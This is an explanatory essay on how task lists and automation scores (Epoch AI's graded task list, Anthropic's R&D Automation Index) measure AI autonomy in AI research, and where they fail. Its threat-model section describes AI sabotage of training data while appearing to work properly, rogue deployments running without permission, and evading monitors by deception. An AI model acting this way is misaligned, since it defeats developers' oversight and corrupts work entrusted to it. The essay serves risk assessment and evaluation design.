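# Limits of task decomposition for measuring how dangerous AI autonomy has become

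## What it means to measure AI autonomy through tasks

Task decomposition means describing a large piece of work as a set of tasks to draw conclusions about the whole from its parts. AI developers and outside evaluators use it to judge autonomy, meaning how far an AI system carries work through without human direction, correction or approval. They list the tasks in some kind of work, rate or test an AI system on each one, combine the results into a number, and compare that number with a level they consider dangerous. Much of this effort focuses on AI research and development (AI R&D), the science and engineering that produces new AI systems. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" that share of the work on an index from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute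 Epoch AI, grades more than sixty research tasks by how far AI automates them.

### One repair and the work around it

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects raw data, cleans it and passes it on, for example to a team training a new model. Suppose one step crashes, and an AI agent (an AI system that can run commands and edit files on its own) reads the error logs. It finds that a data supplier has changed its date format, rewrites a few lines of the cleaning program and gets it running again.

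A task is a unit of work with a goal and an output, small enough to rate or test by itself. The repair fits this definition well because its goal is a running program, its output is changed code, and anyone can check the result in a minute. Economists use the word about as broadly. In a review of attempts to predict automation, Epoch AI quotes the economist David Autor's definition, "a unit of work activity that produces output", with examples that range from moving an object to resolving a discrepancy.

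A program can run and still be faulty, though. Perhaps the new lines silently discard every record they cannot read, and most of those records are in Thai. Someone has to check that the cleaned data still suit the programs that use them and that the finished dataset still makes sense. This is integration, which means making separately produced pieces work together as a whole. Someone also has to decide whether losing two percent of the records is acceptable when no instruction mentions a tolerance. This takes judgment, which here means deciding what to do when nobody has supplied the goal, the method or the standard of success. The training team's run may also be reading from the pipeline when the repair is ready. If the repair goes live then, the model will be trained on two versions of the data. A second agent may already be patching the same file, too. Coordination means handling such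 dependencies between activities that different people or agents carry out or that happen at different times.

Adding "check the repair" and "decide whether to deploy it" to the list of tasks is sometimes enough. But what needs checking depends on what the agent changed and who is using the data that night, so these tasks are much harder to rate in isolation than the repair itself.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar real case, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would expect a person to take two or three days. It does not say who decided to roll out the fix, or on what grounds. Anthropic also describes how its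 employees' work changes with experience. Newcomers carry out a task that someone else has specified, more experienced staff receive a goal and find their own method, and the most senior decide which problems deserve attention. By mid-2026, in Anthropic's view, Claude could work out the method for a given goal, but large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals.

### Why long stretches of autonomous work cause concern

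The pipeline repair takes an evening, but most of the concern is about long-horizon work, which would take a skilled person days or longer and in which early choices shape later ones. An agent may make a bad assumption on the first day of a three-week project and build on it for the remaining twenty days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that agents act on the world directly, so people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm. Researchers describe such dangers in threat models, which are accounts of how the harm would come about.

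One threat model is AI that speeds up its own development. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, who saw two routes to harm. The first is that people understand and control less of the research as AI does more of it, partly because the process leaves fewer results that a human can read and less time to read them. The second is that faster progress gives everyone less time to notice a dangerous new capability and respond. In the extreme case, each generation of AI helps to build a better one, until the systems design their successors unaided. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and warns that today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and that this misalignment could compound as models build their successors.

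Some acceleration is already visible. In November 2026, after eleven weeks of work with internal data, the nonprofit evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the speed-up. Much of the evidence comes from problems with clear answers, and it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

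That uncertainty also divided the workshop. Some participants reasoned that every newly automated task speeds up the automation of the rest. Others suspected that the tasks AI has taken over so far are systematically easier to delineate, describe and assess than the rest, in which case quick progress through them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter soon, since each side can explain away what the other regards as proof.

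Sabotage is a different threat, in which an AI does harm through work that people have trusted it with while appearing to do the work properly. The agent that repairs the pipeline might also insert a filter that removes certain training examples, shaping the next model to suit its own ends. Workshop participants raised this kind of possibility, saying that with less human oversight, misaligned agents could turn the research process toward their own goals. Anthropic has written a separate Sabotage Risk Report, which METR reviewed in unredacted form. Sabotage is a problem for measuring autonomy through tasks because an honest agent and a competent saboteur would both score highly on "repair the pipeline".

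The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It reports that experts disagree widely about such scenarios, with some finding them implausible and others considering human extinction a possible outcome. METR has studied a smaller, nearer-term version called a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that those agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected their robustness to grow substantially within months.

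The number of research tasks that AI has automated is a better measure of some of these threats than others. It is most relevant to self-acceleration, which depends on how much of the research AI can do. It is less relevant to sabotage, which may need only one well-placed step, and to staying hidden on a company's computers, which is not a research task.

### Capability is one part of danger

Whether an AI system does harm depends on what it can do and on what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, treats loss of control as possible only when a system has both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. The study distinguishes loss of control from the single instances of unsanctioned behaviour found in laboratory tests.

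How dangerous an agent is also depends on its access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes affordances, the resources and opportunities available to a system, from permissions, its authorizations to use them. An agent that is only allowed to edit one data-cleaning program can spoil one dataset. If the same agent had an administrator's password for the whole cluster, it would get the same score on the repair task but could do far more damage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies methods from safety engineering, lists permissions beyond what the task requires first among its hazards.

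The last part is whether people would notice trouble and could stop it. Two other hazards on that list concern the pipeline itself. People or programs may integrate AI output without independently verifying it, and the work may move faster than overseers can detect a problem and intervene. In a sign of this pressure, Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was producing so much more code. Whether people notice also depends partly on the AI. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) lists three factors, which are motive, harmful capability, and the ability to evade monitoring, for instance by deceiving or persuading the monitors.

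In most of these accounts the parts have to come together for serious harm, which makes it hard to trade one against another on a single scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) tries a subtraction:

$$G(t) = C_{AI}(t) - C_{control}(t)$$

Here $C_{AI}$ is the consequential capability of AI in a particular deployment at time $t$, $C_{control}$ is the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt it, and $G$ is the gap between them. The formula is more of a reminder than a measure, because nobody has calibrated the two quantities on a common scale. Its proposers recommend a separate requirement for each kind of failure, since improvements elsewhere could hide weak protection in one critical place if everything were added into a total. Anthropic similarly separates its own figures in *Measurements for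 understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, keeping the share of research that AI performs apart from how well people oversee AI agents and from how the company divides its computing power.

### From a list of tasks to a verdict

A task score is therefore mainly evidence about capability and use. Even inferring these from a score takes five steps, each of which requires an assumption that the earlier steps do not establish.

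1. List the tasks. Someone writes down what the work consists of: watch the pipeline, diagnose a failure, repair it. This assumes that the list covers the work that matters, because an omitted task cannot change the result.
2. Choose their size. "Fix the date format" and "keep the training team supplied with sound data" can both describe the same night's work, and an agent might do the first perfectly and fail at the second. The assumption is that cutting the work at these points leaves nothing important in the cuts.
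3. Rate or test each task. Experts may assign a grade, or the AI may attempt the task under controlled conditions. Tests can also yield a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. Either way, performance on the isolated task has to predict performance inside the real work.
4. Add up. An evaluator might average the grades, or count the tasks above a certain grade, with or without weights. The rule should reflect how the parts actually produce the outcome. If one bad deployment decision can ruin the dataset, an average that treats it as one item in fifty is the wrong rule.
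5. Compare the total with a danger threshold. This assumes that risk really does change somewhere near the chosen line.

Developers have defined that threshold quite differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* quotes two definitions from 2025. Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was AI progress substantially faster than historical rates as a result of using the AI. A list of tasks can help measure the first, since it concerns a job. The second concerns the speed of a whole field, which can't be calculated by adding up task grades without a theory of how tasks produce progress.

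A model can also cross a warning threshold while the catastrophic risk from it remains low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Where task lists come from

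Crystal and Ellington (2004), in *Task analysis and human-computer interaction*, trace the idea of breaking work into measurable pieces to Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who timed workers with a stopwatch to set a standard duration for each task. Taylor's method raised factory output but treated unskilled workers as parts of a machine, and it lost relevance as jobs came to demand more initiative and decision-making. Between 1927 and 1932, researchers in the Hawthorne studies at a Western Electric plant set out to measure how lighting affected performance. They concluded that the attention workers received during the study mattered more than the lighting, and that the workplace was a social system. Even in factory work, then, output depended partly on factors that a list of tasks leaves out.

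Later methods analyzed work in more depth. In 1967 John Annett and Keith Duncan introduced hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into subtasks and operations and adds plans for carrying them out, including what to do when circumstances change. Cognitive task analysis followed, which uses interviews and observation to try to draw out what experts know but rarely put into words. It was partly a response to the complaint, quoted by Crystal and Ellington, that traditional decomposition has "an overly restricted scope" for intricate, knowledge-intensive work.

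Meanwhile, employers and governments needed descriptions of whole occupations for hiring, training and statistics. They got them from job analysis, the systematic study of what a job involves. To meet this need, the US government created the Dictionary of Occupational Titles and later replaced it with the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET). O\*NET describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks and required skills, and economists now routinely use it to estimate which work AI might affect.

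Those estimates have differed greatly depending on whether researchers assessed whole occupations or individual tasks. According to Epoch AI's review, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers in 2013 whether whole occupations could be automated, extrapolated from the answers, and put about half of US employment at high risk. Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks within jobs instead and estimated 9 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The two figures cover different countries, but other task-based studies also typically produced far lower estimates than Frey and Osborne's.

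O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. Its nearest occupation has fifteen tasks, and the first, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could cover nearly everything an AI engineer does. Newer task lists were therefore written specifically for AI research.

Tasks give two people who disagree about whether a model is "fairly autonomous" something to check, because they can both watch it attempt ten pipeline repairs. Different models can attempt the same tasks, and an evaluator can repeat the exercise next year. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* defends splitting up risk on similar grounds, as a way to replace an intractable overall assessment with parts that people can measure. However, Toner and colleagues point out that AI evaluations drastically under-represent "messy" tasks, those with vague specifications,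 a lot of context, other people to deal with or success that is hard to measure. This is because clean tasks are easier to specify and repeat.

### Two opposite errors

A task score can overstate autonomy because an agent can do every measured task well and still need people for the rest of the work. Suppose an agent diagnoses, repairs and restarts as well as an expert, and the evaluator records all three tasks as automated. If an engineer still has to find the missing Thai records, decide how much loss is tolerable and arrange the timing with the training team, the agent has not completed the work without human direction, correction or approval. It would be a mistake to read its score as full autonomy.

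A task list can also understate danger when the AI reaches the result by a route that is not on the list. Epoch AI concedes that its own proposal has this limit, because future systems may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, and a list drawn from human workflows would miss that progress entirely. For example, human researchers write memos to share their findings, but AI systems may share results in other ways and never need to write one. In the pipeline case, an agent might ignore the broken step and generate substitute data itself. The training run would then go ahead even though the agent's grade for repairing pipelines stayed low.

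A single score can contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The first grows with the amount of connecting work that the task list leaves out, and the second grows as the AI's methods diverge from the human methods used to draw up the list. An evaluator can look for the first by giving the AI a whole project and comparing the outcome with its scores on the separate tasks. The second is harder to detect because nobody has written a test for a method that nobody thought of.

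## How Anthropic and Epoch AI turned research work into an automation score

Two attempts to measure AI R&D automation turn a list of tasks into a number. Epoch AI published a graded task list in June 2026. Anthropic followed in September with its R&D Automation Index, the source of the widely reported 26 percent figure. Both use a scale from 0 to 5, but they compile and grade their tasks in very different ways.

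### Why Epoch AI wanted a list

Epoch AI's proposal came from dissatisfaction with forecasts of when AI will take over AI research. Forecasters usually extend a trend, and Epoch AI thinks they mostly choose trends that are easy to measure. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, extends a trend in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power behind AI models, adjusted for better algorithms) five years ahead to the point where AI could do the research itself. But this requires deciding how much compute equals a top AI researcher, and Epoch AI sees little basis for that decision except "vibes".

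The scenario *AI 2027* instead extends METR's time horizon to forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder and later automate research. The length of task an AI can complete is closer to research ability than compute is, but the tests behind the time horizon leave out a lot. Epoch AI contrasts giving extra training to GPT-2, a small, old language model, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success. An AI could become excellent at retraining small models without showing whether it can coordinate the five projects.

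This complaint is about missing coordination and judgment. Epoch AI's remedy is to list everything the research consists of, so that forecasters can at least see what they are not measuring. When a benchmark score (a result on a standard set of test problems) goes up, they could look up which parts of the job the improvement covers and which it doesn't. Surveys could also include questions about researchers' uplift on each listed task, which is how much faster or better they work with AI than without it. A company could sort the logs of its own AI use under entries such as "deciding what experiment to run next". Developers could use the entries as a common vocabulary in the documents they release with new models.

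O\*NET is too coarse to serve as that list, even at its most detailed level. Epoch AI doesn't blame its builders, who set out to map every job in the US economy before large language models existed. A list covering one kind of work at a handful of companies can be far more detailed.

### Over sixty tasks in six categories

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled the list from a literature review and brainstorming. Epoch AI published it in a newsletter for more informal and opinionated pieces, which represent their authors' views, not necessarily the institute's.

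Anthropic and Epoch AI first collected all the tasks they could find in current AI R&D, then grouped them into six categories that correspond to parts of the research cycle. Each category has its own inputs and outputs. Category 4, "Run", includes carrying out training runs and deploying AI systems to the public. Its input could be a benchmark and the software and infrastructure needed to run it, and its output could be the final results.

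The "Run" category has three subcategories, each divided into individual tasks. Monitoring runs involves watching training and evaluation in progress, catching problems as they appear and fixing them. Hardware operations involves keeping large computing clusters working, in use and quick to recover from failures. Inference reliability engineering does the same for the systems that serve a finished model to users.

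The authors considered grouping the tasks by stage of model development instead: pre-training on large amounts of data, post-training to shape the model's behaviour, and inference, when the finished model is in use. They decided against it because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would fall under several stages and others would fit none.

Anthropic and Epoch AI split a task if it contained subtasks that AI would plausibly automate at very different times. In the data-pipeline repair, for example, an AI may already be able to find out why the cleaning program crashed, yet take much longer to become trustworthy at deciding how many lost records are acceptable. If the whole repair were graded as one task, it would get a middling grade that showed neither fact.

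The authors also went into more detail on tasks that need what AI researchers call taste, a feel for which ideas are worth pursuing, because people seem to disagree about it. Their example is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, meaning to use far more computing power on a method that has worked in small trials. The list therefore includes some decisions that a breakdown into tasks would otherwise miss, at least where the authors could name them in advance.

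### The scale from 0 to 5

Each task then received a grade for how far current AI automates it:

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task in a way that matters | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
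| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and stitch the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for interpreting the scores. Level 3 explicitly leaves integration and judgment to a person. At level 4, the AI does most of the integration within the task, and the person uses their judgment to make the request and decide whether to accept the result. This is still some way from autonomy, because a person still directs, corrects and approves the work, though less often. The scale doesn't mention coordination, which can affect a score only if the list includes a task for it, such as scheduling work between two teams.

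The authors graded current AI using their own estimates, and they call the approach "quite subjective". They suggest others could do better, for example with companies' internal benchmarks. They hope an improved version could become a metric that forecasters extrapolate over time.

They foresee two difficulties with such a metric. First, nobody knows which tasks AI must automate to set off an "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration expected from recursive self-improvement. It could begin well before every task reaches level 5, because AI that only makes people much faster still accelerates the research. Second, the work will change. New tasks may appear, and if AI stops working the way human researchers do, the authors would have to redraw the list.

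They also note that even with a complete list, someone would still have to measure how AI performs on each task. This list is a first attempt, and they invite AI researchers to report tasks that are missing or badly described. They want later versions to have less overlap and fewer gaps. They present the approach as one more signal to consider alongside benchmarks and time horizons.

### How Anthropic built its basket of work

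Anthropic published its index on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Such a slowdown would be hard to agree on or check if outsiders could not see how fast each company was moving. As Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic argued for doing everything possible to narrow the gap between what the labs and the public know. It set out its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements.

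The index starts from records of real work. For each week of July 2026, Anthropic sampled 20 percent of its staff, and a Claude agent reconstructed each person's week from internal documents and Slack messages. This yielded about 15,000 granular tasks, which Anthropic grouped into 542 nodes, each representing a kind of work. Epoch AI, by comparison, has "over sixty" tasks.

Epoch AI brainstormed a list of the tasks that make up AI research, while Anthropic's method reconstructs what its employees did in a particular month. The brainstormed list can include a task that hardly anyone performed in July, while the reconstructed one can pick up routine work that nobody would think to list, provided that it left some trace in a message or document.

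Anthropic then kept the basket of research work fixed, much as statistical offices measure inflation by pricing the same goods every month, so that the total changes when prices change and not when shoppers switch from beef to chicken. A higher score should therefore mean that AI is doing more of the same kinds of work, not that staff have moved on to work that is easier to automate. However, the fixed basket ties every comparison to July, so a February score describes how much AI was doing in February of the kinds of work that occupied staff in July.

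### How a node gets its grade

One AI agent gathers evidence of how far AI is carrying out the work in a node, and a separate model, the judge, reads that evidence and assigns an automation level. Anthropic's staff also supply ratings. The judge's trustworthiness depends partly on how often people who know the work agree with its grades. Anthropic then combines the nodes, using weights so that some can count more than others.

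To see how these steps connect, suppose a training run stalls. An engineer posts the error message in Slack, and Claude suggests a possible cause. The engineer confirms it, fixes the code that loads the run's saved progress, restarts the run, and tells the evaluation team that the new model will be a day late.

If this engineer is in the week's sample, the agent might extract four tasks from the Slack thread and the incident notes: finding the cause, fixing the code, restarting the run, and rescheduling the evaluation. The repair work could go into a node called "recover failed training runs", with similar tasks from other people's weeks. Rescheduling might well go into a different node with other planning tasks. The engineer handled all of it in one afternoon as a single problem, but the repair and the rescheduling would then receive separate grades.

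When Anthropic wants a score for August, the evidence-gathering agent looks for signs of how staff recovered failed runs that month. It might find a dozen incidents. In most of them, an engineer typed a short request, Claude found the cause, wrote the fix and restarted the run, and the engineer read the change before approving it. The judge should grade this as "leads". If the engineers had still been choosing between several causes that Claude suggested and fitting its patches into their own code, the right grade would have been "collaborates". If the February evidence shows engineers asking Claude what an error message meant and then doing most of the repair themselves, the February grade should be "assists".

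The last step is the weight. In the simplest version, where every node has one level in a given month, the share of work at or above level $k$ in month $t$ is

$$S_k(t) = \sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}[\ell_i(t) \geq k]$$

$w_i$ is the weight of node $i$, $\ell_i(t)$ is its automation level, and the weights add up to 1. The bracketed term equals 1 if the node has reached level $k$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose "recover failed training runs" carries 0.4 percent of the total weight. When it rises from "collaborates" to "leads", the share of work that Claude leads goes up by 0.4 percentage points. Its earlier rise from "assists" to "collaborates" added nothing to that share, even if it changed the engineers' working day just as much. That rise increased only the share at or above "collaborates".

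Such a share can therefore stay near zero for months while AI does more and more of the work, then rise quickly once many nodes pass the same threshold.

### What Anthropic found

According to Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Over 90 percent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above. Claude was not fully autonomous in any subset Anthropic measured.

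These figures give a rough distribution. No subset had reached full autonomy, so the 26 percent is all work at "leads". Subtracting it from the 90 percent or more at "collaborates" or above leaves at least 64 percent at "collaborates". At most 10 percent was below that. So in August, Claude did large chunks of the typical piece of AI research at Anthropic and, if "collaborates" means what it does on Epoch AI's scale, a person still made the decisions and put the pieces together.

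In the headline figure of 26 percent, "leads" includes a person who supervises and approves, so the figure is not the share of research that happened without people. It also doesn't mean that research went 26 percent faster, since turning a share of the work into a speed-up takes further assumptions.

The change since February is more striking. In half a year, at least a quarter of the measured work moved from a level where people coordinated the pieces to one where they mostly supervised. Wheatley describes this shift as the one to worry about, because an AI that leads makes more of the consequential decisions, possibly including which direction the research should take. Whether it chooses the direction depends on which nodes are in the 26 percent, since an AI could lead much of the debugging and data cleaning while people still chose every research direction.

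People soon began to extrapolate the trend, as Epoch AI had hoped they would one day do with such a measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI R&D. Todd forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. The second forecast goes beyond the August results, in which no measured subset of the work had reached that level.

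### The limits Anthropic sets out

Anthropic presents the results as a snapshot of one company. They cover its own staff's work with its own models, some of which it may not have released. Another developer with a different mix of projects could get a different figure from the same method.

Anthropic also expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow frontier AI development. The index measures how a company uses AI, which the company can choose to change. If Anthropic agreed to keep people more closely involved in training new models, the share of work that Claude leads could fall without Claude becoming less capable. Similarly, a low score at another company might reflect caution or a shortage of computing power for its agents as much as a weaker model.

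The index also leaves out the quality of oversight, since Anthropic reports its figures on agents and their monitoring separately. A person supervises any node graded "leads", but the grade doesn't measure how carefully they do so.

Anthropic's own staff and models also produced all of these figures. To let others check them, the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics such as the index. The public may still not see the evidence. When METR assessed the acceleration of Anthropic's research that November, it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

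## Choosing the tasks and deciding how finely to split them

Before rating an AI on tasks, an evaluator chooses which tasks to list and how large each one is. These choices can change the final number as much as a new model does. People who study industrial work have faced them for decades. Unlike a plain list of tasks, Annett and Duncan's hierarchical task analysis includes rules for when each task has to happen and a reason to stop splitting.

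### Starting from goals

Annett and his colleagues developed hierarchical task analysis to train people who ran steel and petrochemical plants. Automation had made this work less physical, but operators now had to monitor and control complex machinery, which timing and listing their movements didn't capture. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) explains that the analyst begins with goals because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes, depending on the circumstances. A list of actions can therefore mislead anyone who doesn't know what the actions were for.

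A goal here is a state that someone can check. For the data pipeline, it might be "the training team has complete, correctly formatted data by 6 a.m." The analyst breaks this into subgoals and describes the work towards each one as an operation. Besides its goal, an operation has an input (the circumstances that call for it), an action, and feedback (the sign that the goal has been reached). For the repair, the input is an alarm that the cleaning program has stopped, and the action is to read the logs and change the code. The feedback could be that the program runs again, or that today's record count matches yesterday's. Only the second check would catch an agent that silently discards the Thai records. Annett thinks analysts commonly underestimate problems with feedback, perhaps because they describe tasks as "do x" when they should write "achieve state x".

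A plan then sets out when to carry out each operation. The simplest plan is a fixed sequence, such as diagnose, repair, restart. A plan can also contain a decision, such as waiting to deploy the repair if a training run is reading from the pipeline, or require two operations at once, such as watching for new failures while fixing the current one. Crystal and Ellington argue that plans can describe contingencies, decision points and parallel activities, in reply to critics who have called the method too simple for complicated work.

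A flat task inventory lists the tasks, often with ratings of their frequency and importance, but drops the plans. For example, the ergonomist Andrew Shepherd's analysis of supermarket checkouts, which Annett reproduces, has five main operations: set up the till, deal with customers' purchases, complete the till operations at the end of the shift, clean the conveyor, and refer to the supervisor. Under the plan, the cashier refers to the supervisor when a problem arises that the cashier cannot deal with. The hard part is recognizing such a problem. A flat inventory omits that condition, so "refer to supervisor" looks like one of the easiest entries, which an AI could do by sending a message.

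Plans can also describe coordination. Annett and two colleagues analyzed a warship's anti-submarine team, which has to keep scanning for new threats while classifying the ones it has found. For each operation, they noted who passes what to whom. For example, to check a suspicious contact against the charts, the sonar operator informs a director, who confers with the principal warfare officer, who asks the officer of the watch to plot the position. The researchers used these notes to build a way of scoring teamwork. Splitting work into parts can therefore preserve the coordination, as long as the plans are kept along with the parts.

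Epoch AI and Anthropic both grade pieces of work one at a time. In the example of the stalled training run, separate grades for restarting the run and rescheduling the evaluation would not show whether an AI realizes that restarting the run makes it necessary to reschedule the evaluation. An evaluator could fix this with little extra work by listing the plan as a separate item ("notice who depends on the run and tell them about the delay") and grading that too. This works as long as someone can write the plan in advance, which is doubtful for open-ended research.

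### When to stop splitting

"Repair the pipeline" includes "find the cause", which includes "read the log", and so on down to keystrokes. Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop splitting an operation when

$$p \times c \le k$$

where $p$ is the probability of failure, $c$ is what a failure would cost the whole system, and $k$ is the level the analyst judges acceptable. Suppose restarting the program fails one time in twenty and each failure wastes ten minutes. The expected loss is half a minute, so "restart the program" can stay as it is. Approving the cleaned data may also go wrong one time in twenty, but a mistake there costs 200 hours of retraining, for an expected loss of ten hours. That operation deserves splitting into counting the records, reading samples in each language, checking the format that the training programs expect, and deciding how much loss is tolerable. Analysts usually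 have to estimate both quantities.

The reasoning behind such uneven detail comes from Alphonse Chapanis, who studied errors in systems of people and machines. If the errors of the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the whole:

$$\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots + \sigma_n^2$$

A part with a typical error of 10 contributes 100 to the total, and a part with a typical error of 2 contributes 4. Halving the large error removes 75, while eliminating the small one removes only 4, so the analyst should look for the few large sources of error. Errors may well be correlated when one AI agent does every step. If the agent misunderstands the new date format, it can write a faulty repair and then a faulty check that passes the repair.

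Large organizations often use a fixed number of levels instead, such as job, task and subtask. Annett objects that this gives some parts too much detail and others too little. Epoch AI avoids this problem by splitting tasks according to when they are likely to be automated, though it adds that others could choose different levels of detail. This rule suits a forecast because it separates what AI can do now from what it may do later. It suits a danger assessment less well, because it can leave together two steps that AI will master in the same month, even if a failure in one wastes ten minutes and a failure in the other ruins a model.

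For Annett, how finely to split a task depends on the purpose of the analysis and on who is doing the work. A training course for novices needs far more detail than a study of experienced staff using redesigned equipment. "Check that the data look sound" doesn't need to be split when an experienced engineer does it at a glance and rarely errs, but an AI agent may fail at some part of it that no engineer would think to write down. Applied strictly, Annett's rule would require a new breakdown whenever a new model fails in new places, and scores would then not be comparable from year to year.

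In practice, analysts often leave the stopping rule out. Annett cites a survey in which only half of the studies using the method specified one. In another study, most of the students, who had some training in the method, struggled to construct an adequate hierarchy for painting a door or making a cup of tea. Annett also concedes that direct evidence of the method's reliability and validity is scarce. Two competent evaluators could easily split the same research job differently, and if they then count tasks, they will get different scores.

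### How task size changes the score

Suppose a job has ten tasks and AI does four of them. Someone then splits one of those four into five smaller tasks, and AI does all five. The share of tasks that AI does rises from 40 to 57 percent, although neither the AI nor the job has changed. Splitting a task that AI cannot do lowers the share.

| List | Tasks | Tasks AI does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | 40% |
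| One task that AI does, split into five | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| One task that AI cannot do, split into five | 14 | 4 | 29% |

In general, if AI does $a$ of $n$ tasks and someone splits one of these into $m$ parts, the score becomes

$$\frac{a + m - 1}{n + m - 1}$$

which approaches 100 percent as $m$ grows. Splitting that single task into 51 parts would raise the score from 40 to 90 percent.

Some published measures could change depending on how finely work is split into tasks. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) describes one by Handa and colleagues, who calculated what fraction of an occupation's O\*NET tasks appeared in conversations with Claude. Researchers using O\*NET can count roughly 20,000 task statements, 332 intermediate work activities or 41 general ones, and a count at one level may not match a count at another.

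The choice of task sizes can bias the result even when nobody intends it. Some of Toner and colleagues' workshop participants suspected that AI has so far taken over the tasks that are easiest to delineate. If so, those tasks are probably also easier to split. Debugging has obvious stages, for example, while "choose a research direction" usually stays a single task. This would raise the automated share in an unweighted count, whereas Epoch AI's extra detail on tasks that need taste would lower it. An evaluator can find out how much this matters by grading the same work at two task sizes and publishing both results.

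Weighting by time removes the double counting:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i h_i d_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the number of hours that task $i$ takes, and $d_i$ is 1 if AI does it and 0 if not. If each of the ten original tasks takes four hours, AI does 16 of the 40 hours of work. After the split, the five small tasks take the same four hours in total, so the score stays at 40 percent.

The score changes if splitting a task changes how its parts are graded. Suppose AI can handle three hours of a four-hour task and a person must do the rest. Listed as one task, it may count as "not done". If it is split in two, the three hours count as AI's work and the score rises to 47.5 percent. The finer list is more informative, but its scores are not comparable with those from the coarser one. Anthropic's index can change in the same way, since its headline figure counts only work graded "leads" or above.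 According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the index's 542 nodes sit at several levels, and 378 of them are the most specific kind. With about 15,000 sampled tasks, each specific node covers about forty on average. If Claude leads thirty of those forty tasks and assists with ten, all forty still get a single grade.

Weighting tasks by time also requires knowing how long each task would take a skilled person without AI, and few organizations have that data. Ordinary timesheets don't provide it. If AI finishes 16 hours' worth of human work in minutes, staff will record only the 24 hours they worked themselves, and AI's share will appear to be close to zero. Putka and colleagues describe a measure by Appel and colleagues that comes closer, weighting each task by its share of human hours and adjusting for importance and frequency.

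Estimates of those hours may be poor. In a chapter of the *Handbook of Industrial, Work and Organizational Psychology* (Anderson, Ones and colleagues, 2001), Juan Sanchez and Edward Levine found it paradoxical that analysts still asked experts how long tasks took when computers in trucks and call centres already recorded it. Someone must also decide where to count the hours between tasks, such as those spent reading a colleague's code or settling who goes first. If these hours are left out, the weighted score omits much of the integration and coordination. Weighting by time also gives a ten-minute decision to deploy almost no weight, even when much depends on it.

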